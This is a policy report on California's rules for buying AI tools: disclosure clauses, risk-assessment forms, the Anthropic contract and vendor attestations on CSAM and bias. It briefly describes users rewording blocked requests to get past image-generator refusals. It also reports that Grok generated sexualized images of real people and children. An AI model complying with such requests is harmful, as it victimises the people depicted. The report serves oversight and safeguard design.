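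Vendors thus gained a clearer test for disclosure but accepted harsher consequences for failing to disclose. It is unclear how much influence their comments had. After a March 2024 forum on other IT terms, the California Department of General Services published vendors' general feedback with the state's responses, but no similar document has been found for the December forum.

### An example: transcribing calls

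Suppose a company bids to run a call centre for a state health program. Its product transcribes each call, and a language model from another developer writes a summary for the caseworker.

If state employees will use the product, it is a deliverable and the company must disclose it. The company must also disclose it if only its own staff will use it, because the model will examine callers' health information and the summaries are part of the service. The disclosure requirement applies even though someone else built the model.

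No standard form is now required, but the company could organize its notice around the old STD 1000:

| Item | What the company could write | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Names, versions and developers of the speech recognition and language models | Whether the developers publish the number of parameters |
| Application and owner | The company's transcription product | Whether a subcontractor hosts any part of it |
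| Description | Turns calls into text and drafts a summary for the case file | Whether other AI features are switched on |
| Uses | Keeping records of calls, not deciding eligibility | How caseworkers will use the summaries |
| Subject area | Calls about health coverage, in the languages the program offers | Whether anyone has tested the product on similar calls |
| Adverse effects | Staff correct each summary, and the company compares error rates across languages and accents | Whether it has the test results to support this |

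The last item needs the most thought. If a summary omits that a caller has lost a job, a caseworker relying on it could wrongly refuse coverage, so it would not be enough for the company to write that its product makes no decisions. A useful answer would explain who checks the summaries and how the program corrects mistakes.

The prison system's form would add questions about data types and user training. These questions are worth answering here even if the department does not ask them, because the calls contain medical details and staff need to know that a fluent summary can be wrong.

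Before signing, the company should get written confirmation that the model's developer will not train on the calls. It should also settle who owns the transcripts. The clauses distinguish between prompts from the state and prompts from the contractor, but a caller from the public is neither the state nor the contractor. The statement of work, the part of the contract that describes the job, could resolve this.

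If the company later wants the model to suggest replies to callers, it must notify the state before it turns the feature on.

### Where the existing duties stop

Of the three areas in N-5-26, the current rules cover harmful bias most fully. Contractors promise a non-discriminatory product, and those with riskier systems must measure bias. But vendors whose products the state rates as low risk don't have to explain how they keep that promise. The old form, which DGS retired a year before Newsom signed the order, came closer to requiring an explanation with its question about adverse effects. The standard terms also don't require vendors to describe their governance, which the order specifically mentions.

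**Illegal content** is covered only by general language. A contractor must comply with the law and reasonably design its AI to avoid unlawful effects, but neither the forms nor the AI clauses mention CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery. State policy prohibits using generative AI to create illicit content or harmful deepfakes, but that rule covers how people use a tool and does not show what the vendor has done to prevent misuse.

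The rules give the least coverage to **civil rights and civil liberties**. They prohibit discrimination and restrict the use of non-public data, but do not address free speech, voting, human autonomy, or unlawful detention and surveillance. A face-matching system that generates no content could raise several of these concerns without triggering a disclosure. To cover such products, DGS and CDT would have to extend the certification beyond generative AI.

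The security section of the same general provisions contains a possible model for an AI safeguards attestation. Unless the statement of work provides otherwise, contractors must keep a signed federal attestation about secure software development, or an equivalent, and give the state a copy on request. The terms list what it must cover, including multi-factor authentication, vulnerability checks and a process for fixing any that are found. An AI safeguards attestation could work the same way, with a list of practices for each of the order's three areas.

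## How a department rates the risk and buys the tool

When a bidder discloses generative AI, the department's purchasing staff must involve the chief information officer (CIO) before buying the product or approving the contract. They must also keep the CIO's confirmation on file; an email is enough, according to the California Department of General Services. The department must also rate the system's risk, which determines how much scrutiny the purchase gets from outside the department.

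### The risk assessment form

Departments rate the risk using the California Department of Technology (CDT) form *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), numbered SIMM 5305-F. CDT first released it in January 2024, restructured it in February 2025 and last revised it in August 2025. Departments must complete the form whenever they buy, renew or build a generative AI system. They must also complete it for older tools, and for free tools if employees enter state data into them. They do not need to complete it when an employee only reads AI-written search results.

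The CIO completes Part 1, which starts with the vendor, the product, the model and version, and the type of license. The CIO then describes how employees do the work now, which parts of it the AI will support, what safeguards the department will use, and which AI features it will switch off.

The information security officer rates the damage a security failure could do, using FIPS 199, a federal standard for classifying information systems. The officer gives separate ratings for unauthorized disclosure, unauthorized changes or destruction, and loss of service.

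The overall risk level is the highest of three levels: this security rating, the risk from the type of data and the risk from the intended use. A system with a low security rating is still high risk if it processes confidential data.

| Level | Data and decisions | Examples on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No personal or confidential data; if the output supports a decision, an expert has verified the original source | Summarizing, grammar correction, translation |
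| Moderate | No personal or confidential data, but the output leads to decisions in public programs, or nobody has verified it; also public-facing and mission-critical systems | Chatbots, code generation, eligibility assessments for housing or income assistance |
| High | Personal or confidential data, or decisions that affect public safety | Medical and financial records, water treatment ratios |

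In practice, the data a tool handles will often determine its risk rating. Eligibility assessments are listed as moderate risk, but few could work without names and incomes, which make them high risk. A tool that only corrects grammar in letters to benefit claimants would also be high risk, because the letters contain personal information. The rating is therefore a poor guide to how much a system could affect someone's life.

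Part 2 is only for moderate and high-risk systems. It lists 20 mandatory safeguards, and the CIO marks each one yes, no or not applicable. Many are ordinary security measures, such as encryption, multi-factor authentication and keeping data in the United States. Three relate closely to the concerns of N-5-26. They require that the system not create deepfakes, that its design avoid illicit content, and that it not improperly carry out mass surveillance.

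The CIO also explains how people will know they are dealing with AI and how they can correct or appeal an error, and says whether the system's decisions affect access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

A CIO can easily check whether employees use multi-factor authentication, but has to rely on the vendor to know how the vendor's model responds to a request for a deepfake. A certification under N-5-26 could give departments a written basis for answers they already have to give.

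### Signatures and consultation

The CIO and the information security officer sign Part 1, certifying the intended use and its risk level. Their counterparts at the agency that oversees the department must sign Part 2. Since August 2025, the signatories have also had to acknowledge that the labor relations officer has received and reviewed the form. If the department later switches on AI features that the form does not describe, it must submit a new form.

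Completed forms are confidential and may be exempt from the state's public records law. A vendor that wants to know how a department rated its product should ask the department directly.

Under section 4986.9 of the California State Administrative Manual, the department must complete the assessment before awarding the contract. If the risk is moderate or high, it must also consult CDT before the award. If the risk is low, it can buy the tool without consulting CDT, unless CDT requires a consultation. The manual requires departments to send CDT the form at every risk level, but CDT has since exempted some office tools.

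For moderate and high-risk systems, the department must also verify that the vendor follows privacy laws and bias mitigation practices, and obtain documentation on how the vendor developed and trained the AI, including where the datasets came from. These requirements are closer to what N-5-26 proposes than any other existing rules for buyers. But the manual gives no test for deciding whether a vendor's bias practices are adequate. It refers departments to a general framework for managing AI risks, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

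### Testing, public notice and human review

Section 4986 contains most of the state's other rules on generative AI. CDT put them into effect on 20 February 2025 with Technology Letter 25-01, the California Department of Technology's *Information Technology (IT) Policies for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (2025). Some apply to all state bodies, and others only to those under the Governor's direct authority. The main duties are:

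- **Testing.** Departments under the Governor must run any proof of concept in a "sandbox", a separate environment that CDT has approved, using only public data. They test for accuracy and relevance, and must deal with risks such as bias and hallucinations.
- **Public notice.** When a state body uses generative AI to communicate with people about government services, it must tell them so and explain how to contact an employee. They must be able to opt out and speak to a real person.
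- **Human review.** In departments under the Governor, people must verify any AI output used for a decision. They must also review what goes into and comes out of the system for bias and misinformation.
- **Monitoring.** Each state body needs a team from several disciplines to watch for new risks for as long as it uses the system.

CDT narrowed one of these rules in February 2026. The manual had prohibited employees from entering confidential data into "commercially available" generative AI, which could have ruled out almost any AI tool the state buys. The California Department of General Services' revised *Acceptable Use of GenAI* (2026) applies the ban only to systems that the employee's organization has not issued, authorized or approved.

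Departments also write their own rules, which can differ from the manual. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* has the older wording on commercial tools. It also entitles anyone who contests an AI-assisted outcome to human review, so a vendor selling to the prison system would have to support those reviews.

### A shortcut for office tools

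In 2026 the California Department of Technology (CDT) opened a faster way to buy tools for ordinary office work. It negotiated the Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) contracts with vendors, so state and local bodies can order from them without running their own competition. The contracts took effect on 29 June and are for low-risk uses such as drafting, summarizing and scheduling, according to CDT's *New Statewide IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contracts* (2026).

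The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025), or SIMM 150, is a shorter risk form for general office productivity tools. The CIO ticks categories of use instead of describing a whole business process, but the CIO and the information security officer must still sign the form. Departments can use it only for public information, and not for automated decision systems or anything that materially affects people's health, safety or welfare.

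Four safeguards apply to every use on the short form. A qualified expert reviews the output, the department keeps AI-generated content identifiable, and any live internet search covers only ca.gov sites. The department must also limit the tool to groups of users who do not handle confidential or personal data. If users work with such data in the same product, the department must complete the full form.

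The procedure for ordering is PS-033, the California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process*. A buyer first reads the vendor's contract and the user instructions. It then completes Order Request Form 20A, which state bodies submit through CDT's online intake system and local governments send to CDT's contract administrator. The risk assessment depends on who is buying:

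| Buyer and risk level | Assessment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Department under the Governor, low risk | SIMM 150 or SIMM 5305-F | Keeps the form, does not send it to CDT, and orders |
| Department under the Governor, moderate risk | SIMM 5305-F | Sends the form and waits for CDT's review; CDT may request a consultation |
| Department under the Governor, high risk | SIMM 5305-F | Sends the form, must consult CDT, and waits for its recommendations |
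| Other state bodies and local governments | Their own assessment, which CDT encourages | Order when satisfied |

PS-033 does not fully match the older rules. The California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* (2025), which introduced the short form in October 2025, still required departments to submit it. Now CDT will see the low-risk forms for SITeS orders only if it asks for them, so a department that wrongly rates a tool as low risk may not find out until an audit.

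The State Administrative Manual also requires consultation for every moderate-risk purchase, while PS-033 lets CDT decide whether to require it. The manual applies its risk assessment to state bodies outside the Governor's authority, but PS-033 only encourages them to assess the risk themselves. Since PS-033 instructs buyers to follow the manual, a cautious body outside the Governor's authority would complete SIMM 5305-F anyway.

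### The Anthropic agreement

Claude, an AI assistant, was the first product available to all state agencies through SITeS. Its developer is Anthropic, a San Francisco company that the federal government had designated a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Newsom announced the deal on 29 June (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership*, 2026). State agencies, cities and counties get 50% off the price per user, free training and technical help from Anthropic's developers. *California Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools to State* (Maxwell, 2026) points out that the state released no estimate of costs or savings.

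The announcement does not mention any safeguards that Anthropic had to demonstrate, and neither does the California Department of Technology's longer account of the purchasing arrangements, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). Newsom instead made the buyers responsible. StateScoop reported that agencies must ensure accuracy, transparency and privacy, and that the state will evaluate each deployment under its AI policies.

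Any conditions on Anthropic would be in the contract. According to PS-033, the vendor contracts are on Cal eProcure, the state's purchasing website, and on CDT's procurement portal. A reviewer can check these contracts for the standard generative AI clauses and for any statement by Anthropic about illegal content, bias or civil rights. The announcements alone are not evidence that Anthropic passed a review of its safeguards.

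The state made the deal to offer an AI assistant to every department without waiting for the certification recommendations, which were due 29 days later. But in the announcement, Newsom credits N-5-26 with having "strengthened civil rights and privacy" in the state's AI purchasing.

Some of the existing uses he mentions do not look low risk. CDT and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services use Claude to find and fix security flaws in state software, and the risk form lists code analysis as moderate. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses Claude to improve customer service, which the form also lists as moderate. The Department of Health Care Services uses Claude in internal work on Medicaid, which would be high risk if it involved patients' records.

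These departments may have bought Claude in other ways. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* repeats a prediction, first reported by Politico, that many departments will move their existing use to the new contract. Departments that do this for moderate or high-risk work will need the full risk assessment.

Since 1 July, departments that want an AI assistant have been able to use Poppy instead of buying Claude. CDT built Poppy for state employees, and it provides access to models from several companies. More than 2,700 employees in over 70 departments used it during the pilot, according to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026). A department that uses an AI service managed by CDT can count CDT's safeguards on its risk form.

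### Two purchases compared

Suppose a department under the Governor wants two products. One summarizes published reports. The other reads applications for income assistance and drafts a recommendation on whether each applicant is eligible.

| Step | Summarizing assistant | Eligibility tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public information | Names, incomes, Social Security numbers |
| Risk level | Low | High, because of the personal data |
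| Form | SIMM 150 | SIMM 5305-F, Parts 1 and 2 |
| Signatures | The department's CIO and information security officer | Those two, and their counterparts at the agency |
| CDT's role | None, if the department orders through SITeS | Consultation before the award |
| Purchase | Form 20A | Probably a solicitation of its own, since SITeS is for low-risk uses |
| Public notice | A label on published summaries | A notice, an employee to contact and a way to opt out |
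| Human review | An expert checks each summary | A caseworker verifies each recommendation |

The assistant could be in use soon after the two officers sign the form. Its rating will hold only if employees keep to the uses described on the form. If an employee asks it to summarize an uploaded benefits file, the assistant is processing personal information, and the department needs SIMM 5305-F. A department that buys seats for a large and varied staff therefore has to decide who may use them and for what.

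Testing could be the hardest step for the eligibility tool. The department cannot use real applications in a proof of concept, and the manual also calls for blocking sensitive data when the department tests a first working version. So the department may not learn how the tool handles missing pages or unusual family circumstances until the tool is live. At that point, the caseworker's check is the main protection for applicants, and it will work only if caseworkers have time to read the applications themselves.

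The vendor of the eligibility tool can prepare by going through Part 2 before bidding. The department will need to know whether the system keeps auditable logs, whether the vendor trains models on state data, and how an applicant can get an error corrected.

### From no high-risk systems to six

A 2023 law, Assembly Bill 302, requires CDT to give the Legislature a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. These are systems whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The law covers more than generative AI, and it defines high risk by the type of decision, while CDT's form defines it by the data.

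For the first inventory, 198 of 204 state bodies had responded and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (January 2025).

Reporters at the news organization CalMatters had good reason to be surprised by this. Johnson wrote in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* in June 2026 that the state prison system had used software called COMPAS to score incarcerated people for at least a decade. The Employment Development Department, which runs unemployment insurance, had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in late 2020.

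CDT released the second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), that month. It lists six systems in use:

- **COMPAS** assesses the needs of incarcerated people and guides their rehabilitation plans.
- **The California Static Risk Assessment** predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release.
- **A parole tracking system** recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end someone's parole.
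- **Proctorio** flags possible cheating in online exams at California State University.
- **Turnitin** estimates whether the university's students used AI to write their assignments.
- **Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect** sorts unemployment claims by their risk of fraud.

The inventory also includes a tool in development that uses OpenAI's technology to check whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and a discontinued university experiment with screening job applications.

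Johnson attributes the longer list to closer checking by CDT, which questioned agencies about their systems in meetings. But the inventory describes interviews only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can lead agencies to withdraw systems that do not belong on the list, and six agencies withdrew seven systems, but they cannot uncover a system that an agency never mentioned. CDT let agencies add systems after the deadline, but each agency still decides what to report.

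Explanations of safeguards also vary widely across the entries. The prison system bars people with the highest static risk score from its community reentry programs, but it cannot change an automated score. Anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The university acknowledges outside studies showing that AI-writing detectors wrongly flag people's work, especially that of non-native English speakers, and it relies on human review and appeals to catch these errors. The Employment Development Department describes internal reviews and promises a thorough analysis if it finds bias, but it reports no comparison of error rates between groups of claimants. A similar answer in a vendor's attestation would explain how the vendor responds to bias but would not show that it checks for bias.

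The inventory leaves out the courts and the University of California, which the law exempts, and Johnson notes that it also omits the state's generative AI pilot projects. Senate Bill 1248, which would have barred state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems, died in the Legislature in May 2026.

The six systems in use are there to score, flag or recommend, not to generate content. The departments using them may therefore have had no reason to complete SIMM 5305-F, and a certification limited to generative AI could exclude all six.

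## Attesting to safeguards against illegal sexual content

No safeguard stops every attempt to generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate images, so a vendor cannot truthfully promise that its image generator will never produce them. It can attest to the steps it takes to prevent illegal sexual content and to the results it has measured. A reviewer should distrust absolute promises and ask for the records that support these narrower claims.

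### The law in late 2026

Federal prosecutors can use the ordinary child pornography statutes against AI-made sexual images that show an identifiable child, according to an August 2026 summary by the National Association of Attorneys General. If the child is invented, prosecutors have to rely on a federal obscenity law. The distinction goes back to 2002, when the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show children, because making them had harmed no real child.

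In late August 2026, the federal appeals court for the 7th Circuit ruled that the First Amendment protects private possession at home of AI-made abuse images that depict no real person (Jankowicz, 2026, *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*). The judges also urged the Supreme Court to change the law (YAC News, 2026, *First Amendment protects possession of AI-generated child rape media*). The ruling does not bind courts in California, which is in a different circuit, and it would hardly help a vendor anyway, since a company's servers are not a home. In January, a Florida court refused similar protection to a man who had such images on his phone at a diner.

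California's criminal law covers AI-generated sexual material depicting "what appears to be a person under 18 years of age". A filter that detects only real, identifiable children would therefore miss images that are illegal in the state.

The main federal law on intimate images of adults is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly share, or threaten to share, such images without consent, including AI-made images of real people. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. California also targets the making of these images. In a January 2026 letter to the AI company xAI, state Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that it stop creating them and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. On that reading, the company behind a tool can be liable as well as the person who uses it.

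### Safeguards from training to reporting

A developer can begin by removing abuse images from its training data. Many companies do not screen for them, according to Senator Cornyn, who has co-sponsored a bill to encourage screening. Screening may also be less effective than expected. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes preliminary research in which a team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children, but the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. A model that has learned about children and adult nudity might likewise combine the two.

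The finished product then has to recognize and refuse illicit requests. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) recommends also looking for users who keep rewording a blocked request, and slowing them down or referring them to a human reviewer.

Some requests will get through, so the vendor also needs to check the generated images. It can use a classifier, a model that estimates whether an image belongs to a category such as CSAM. Until recently, buyers had little evidence of how well these classifiers worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers" to find new abuse images.

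On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with a published evaluation. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Reviewers at fal, an early partner, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. These figures come from OpenAI and its partners, but a buyer can at least compare them with another vendor's.

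Companies can find known abuse images by matching hashes, which are numbers computed from a file to identify it. A cryptographic hash no longer matches if a single pixel changes. Perceptual hashing, which Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses, tolerates resizing and filters but makes slightly more false matches. Neither method recognizes a newly generated image. Hash matching is most useful for checking what users upload. In 2024, Google found more than 600 instances of apparent CSAM this way in prompts that people had submitted to its generative AI products.

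People also need a way to report images that the automated checks miss. This matters most for intimate images of adults, because a classifier can detect nudity but not whether the person consented. Reviewers can use the 48-hour rule to judge whether a platform responds quickly enough.

Online providers, including AI companies, must report suspected CSAM to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI recommends that each report identify the account, include the prompt and file, give the time and location, and indicate whether the image appears to be AI-generated. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because a company that never looks for abuse will have little to report.

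| Safeguard | Record a buyer can inspect |
|---|---|
| Screening training data | Data sources, screening method and date, number of images removed |
| Refusing requests | Usage policy, standing instructions to the model, dated test results |
| Checking outputs | Classifier's name, version and evaluation; the score at which it blocks an image |
| Matching known images | Source of the hash list, date of the last update, number of matches |
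| Handling user reports | Log showing when each report arrived and when staff acted |
| Reporting to NCMEC | Written procedure, person responsible, number of reports |

Reviewers should never ask vendors for examples of CSAM. Federal law prohibits knowingly possessing it for any purpose, so a vendor that attached a sample to its bid could be committing a crime.

### Why vendors cannot test directly for CSAM

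Engineers usually test a safeguard by trying to defeat it, a practice called red teaming. With CSAM, a successful attack would produce an illegal image. Federal law has no exemption for research. Arkansas exempts this kind of testing, but its exemption doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution. Even Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools to detect child abuse, has to wait for feedback from partners that are allowed to store and review the material.

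Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed that Congress create a narrow safe harbor for testers. The Justice Department could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute them, much as it changed its policy on good-faith computer security research in 2022. A letter would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. Offenders might pose as testers under either approach, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only people who work for the company or have a contract with it.

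Congress had not passed a safe harbor by August 2026, but there has been some progress since 2025:

- **Guidance.** In July 2026 an industry group published advice on lawful substitutes, Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). Testers might, for example, check whether a model can depict both children and nude adults. The group has also created a template for telling NCMEC that a reported image came from a test, so that police do not look for a suspect.
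- **A method that makes no images.** Researchers at MIT and Thorn feed random data into a model and examine how its internal layers respond, stopping before it produces a picture. The method identified every model variant that someone had adapted to generate CSAM, according to WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*. It suits websites that host modified models. It does not show whether a clever prompt could get past the safeguards of an ordinary commercial product.
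- **A federal bill.** Under the U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop benchmarks and run a voluntary testing program for vendors. The bill would also bar federal agencies from buying image models that fail to meet its guidance on such content.
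- **A British plan.** The UK government proposed letting authorized companies and child safety groups test models for CSAM before release, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*.

A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it has tested its CSAM safeguards only indirectly, and a reviewer should not mark it down for that. The reviewer can ask which substitutes the vendor used, who chose them, whether the tests covered several languages and multi-step conversations, and what the vendor fixed afterwards.

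Failure counts also need to be read against the number of attempts. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts mean something very different from 500 in 10 million. A vendor that reports no failures may have tested very little.

Testing for intimate images of adults is easier because a vendor can use photographs of consenting adults. If a vendor sells an image editor but has never tested whether the editor will undress the person in such a photograph, the reviewer should ask why.

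### What a 99% filter lets through

Suppose an image tool receives 10 million requests in a year, of which 100 are for illegal sexual images. Its filter blocks 99% of those 100 requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest.

- **Caught:** 100 × 0.99 = 99 illicit requests, leaving one miss.
- **Wrongly blocked:** 9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000 legitimate requests.
- **Share of blocked requests that were illicit:** 99 ÷ 10,099 = about 1%.

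About 99 of every 100 blocked requests are innocent, even though both error rates look excellent. If the vendor reported them all to NCMEC, it would send 10,000 useless reports along with 99 useful ones, so someone has to check the requests first. At a minute each, that would take one person about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

The 1% depends on how rare illicit requests are. If there were 10,000 of them instead of 100, the same filter would miss 100, and about half of the requests it blocked would be illicit. The 72% that fal reported is therefore not directly comparable with the 1% here, and it also covers only high-confidence flags.

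Persistent users would be more likely to succeed than the single miss suggests. If each reworded request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their odds could be higher. This is a good reason to ask whether the vendor detects repeated attempts.

Now suppose the vendor attests only that it "prohibits illegal sexual content and uses advanced filters to prevent it". This would still be true if the filter caught only half of the illicit requests. It leaves out the catch rate, how the vendor measured it, the 10,000 wrongful blocks, and whether anyone reviews them. Wrongful blocks matter to state buyers because a filter could block images that a health department needs for a leaflet on breast cancer.

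A more useful answer might read: "In March, with the image generator disconnected, our filter blocked 99% of 5,000 test requests. In normal use it wrongly blocks about one legitimate request in 1,000. Trained staff review blocked requests before we report any to NCMEC." The reviewer could then ask for the test report and staffing records. The 99% figure would still be only an estimate of how much the filter catches in normal use, because the vendor cannot count illegal requests that nobody noticed.

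### Developers, builders and resellers

The company that signs a state contract often did not make the model it is selling. It should attest only to what it controls and attach signed statements from others for the rest.

| Company | What it can attest to itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, built-in refusals, tests of the model | How customers have configured the model |
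| Company building on the model | Its instructions to the model, upload and output checks, user reports | How the developer screened the training data and tested the model |
| Reseller | The version it sells and the features it has switched on | Evidence for nearly every safeguard |

The Senate bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who "materially modifies" a model and then distributes it. The same definition makes sense for attestations, because further training can weaken or remove the refusals that the original developer built in. A company that has retrained an open model should run its own tests instead of relying on the original developer's results.

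Cost is a weaker justification than it used to be for small companies that lack these safeguards. Coop, a free tool from the nonprofit ROOST, combines hash matching, human review and reporting to NCMEC, and now works with OpenAI's classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Organizations must apply to use the classifier and be able to review and report flagged images. Approval would be modest evidence that a vendor had a process for doing so.

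The order asks vendors to explain their safeguards only "as applicable", but a product that doesn't generate images can still carry these risks. An assistant that writes only text but accepts uploaded files could receive CSAM, and a document-sharing tool could distribute it. A chatbot that handles only text could be asked for advice on abusing a child.

A vendor that answers "not applicable" should therefore give a reason the buyer can check. For example, a payroll software vendor could state that users cannot upload, store, generate or share images and that the product has no open-ended chat. A vendor whose product accepts uploads but doesn't generate images could skip the questions about image generation and answer those about hash matching, user reports and NCMEC.

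### The Grok incident

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), and is available through his social network, X. In December 2025, the company opened Grok's image generation and editing features to all users. The National Association of Attorneys General cites estimates that users prompted Grok to produce three million sexualized images over eleven days, including about 23,000 depicting children.

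Bonta opened an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter on 16 January, giving the company five days to confirm what it was doing to stop the images. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) that xAI had built a "spicy mode" to generate explicit content and used it in marketing. CalMatters (2026) reported that one of the laws he invoked, on deepfake pornography, had taken effect two weeks earlier.

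A week later, according to a summary in State AG Report, 35 attorneys general asked xAI how it would prevent such images, remove existing ones, deal with the users responsible, let people block Grok from editing their content, and make the safeguards work across the whole platform. The same questions would be useful to a state buyer.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia also accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law. SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin,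 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

Newsom signed N-5-26 about ten weeks after Bonta's letter, so xAI had no certification to sign. If one had existed, the company could have made some statements truthfully even while the images were spreading. The table compares six possible statements with what has since emerged, much of which is still only alleged.

| Possible statement in January 2026 | Would it have been false? |
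|---|---|
| "We prohibit sexual images of children and of people who did not consent." | Not necessarily; a company can have a policy and fail to enforce it |
| "Grok refuses requests to undress real people." | Yes, judging by the images it produced |
| "Users can no longer edit real people into revealing clothes." | Yes, according to Virginia, which says the separate app and website still allowed sexualized images |
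| "We promptly fix known ways around our safeguards." | Disputed; Virginia says the companies did not, and SpaceXSI says it acted promptly |
| "Our training data contains no CSAM." | Unresolved; a woman is suing xAI, alleging that images of her childhood abuse reached Grok |
| "We report CSAM to NCMEC." | Probably not; X's reports led to some of the later arrests of Grok users, according to Techdirt |

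The most general statement would have been the safest for xAI to sign and the least useful to a buyer. The two most clearly false statements describe what the product does. A reviewer could have checked them in minutes with a volunteer's photograph, if the test covered the separate app and website as well as X.

A statement about image editing that was true in November could have become false in December, when xAI opened the feature to everyone. An attestation should therefore give the product's version and list its features, and the vendor should have to update the attestation before launching a new feature.

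Suppose xAI had offered the state a text-only version of Grok. If the certification covered only the product on offer, xAI could have marked most of the image questions "not applicable" while its consumer service was producing these pictures. The order refers to the misuse of bidders' "technologies" in general, which could support a company-wide answer. DGS and CDT would need to make clear on the form that answers must cover the whole company.

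## Attesting to safeguards against bias and civil rights violations

The second and third areas of the order overlap because the harmful bias named in the second often leads to the unlawful discrimination covered by the third. Bias is also hard to see in a single case. Showing that a tool treats one group worse requires comparing many applicants, so a vendor that attests to safeguards against bias should include numbers.

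The order covers models that "display harmful bias or lack governance" to reduce it, so a vendor needs both acceptable results from its model and a sound process for reducing bias. A résumé screener that wrongly rejects older applicants displays harmful bias, however careful its maker was. Governance includes who looks for bias, how often, and what happens when they find it.

Law firms expect the certification to emphasize process. Cleary Gottlieb read the order as focusing on governance and safeguards rather than particular model outputs, and Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) predicts requirements about "demonstrable risk management practices". They may be right, since a company can document its procedures more easily than it can prove the absence of bias. But a form limited to procedures would cover only half of the order's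 sentence.

### Borrowing a definition of harmful bias

Until DGS and CDT define "harmful bias", a vendor has to choose a definition and state it. California anti-discrimination law is the safest starting point because it already applies to state programs. *Government Code section 11135* prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age, disability and national origin in any program the state runs or funds.

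The regulations under that law cover contractors and subcontractors at any tier, and anyone involved in carrying out a state program. A company that runs a call centre for the state is clearly covered. One that only sells software licences might argue that a purchase is not "state support", but relying on that argument would be unwise.

The California Civil Rights Council's *Text of Government Code Section 11135 et seq. Regulations* (2024) prohibits intentional discrimination and disparate impact. A disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, or predictably will, regardless of intent. The regulations set no numerical threshold, but they allow evidence that a benefit works less well for one group or is harder for its members to obtain. They also protect linguistic characteristics, so a benefits chatbot that gives worse answers in Vietnamese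 than in English could raise a legal problem as well as a quality problem.

A disparate impact can still be lawful. In a legal dispute, the argument goes through up to three steps:

1. The person complaining proves that the practice caused a disparate impact or predictably will.
2. The other side proves that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate purpose that outweighs the impact, and that it actually serves that purpose. Speculation is not enough.
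3. The person complaining can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve the purpose equally well.

A department that has to defend an AI tool at the second step will probably ask the vendor for evidence that the tool works. If the vendor never checked whether the tool's scores predict anything useful, the department may have no defence. If a contractor is found to have broken the law, the state must take at least one of several actions, including ending its funding, attaching conditions to that funding, and barring the company from future support.

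Separate rules apply when an employer uses automated systems to recruit, hire or promote people. According to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025), the rules took effect on 1 October 2025 and require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years. They cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they include ranking software that generates no content. Foley's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes an example from the rules: a system that analyses an applicant's tone of voice or facial expressions.

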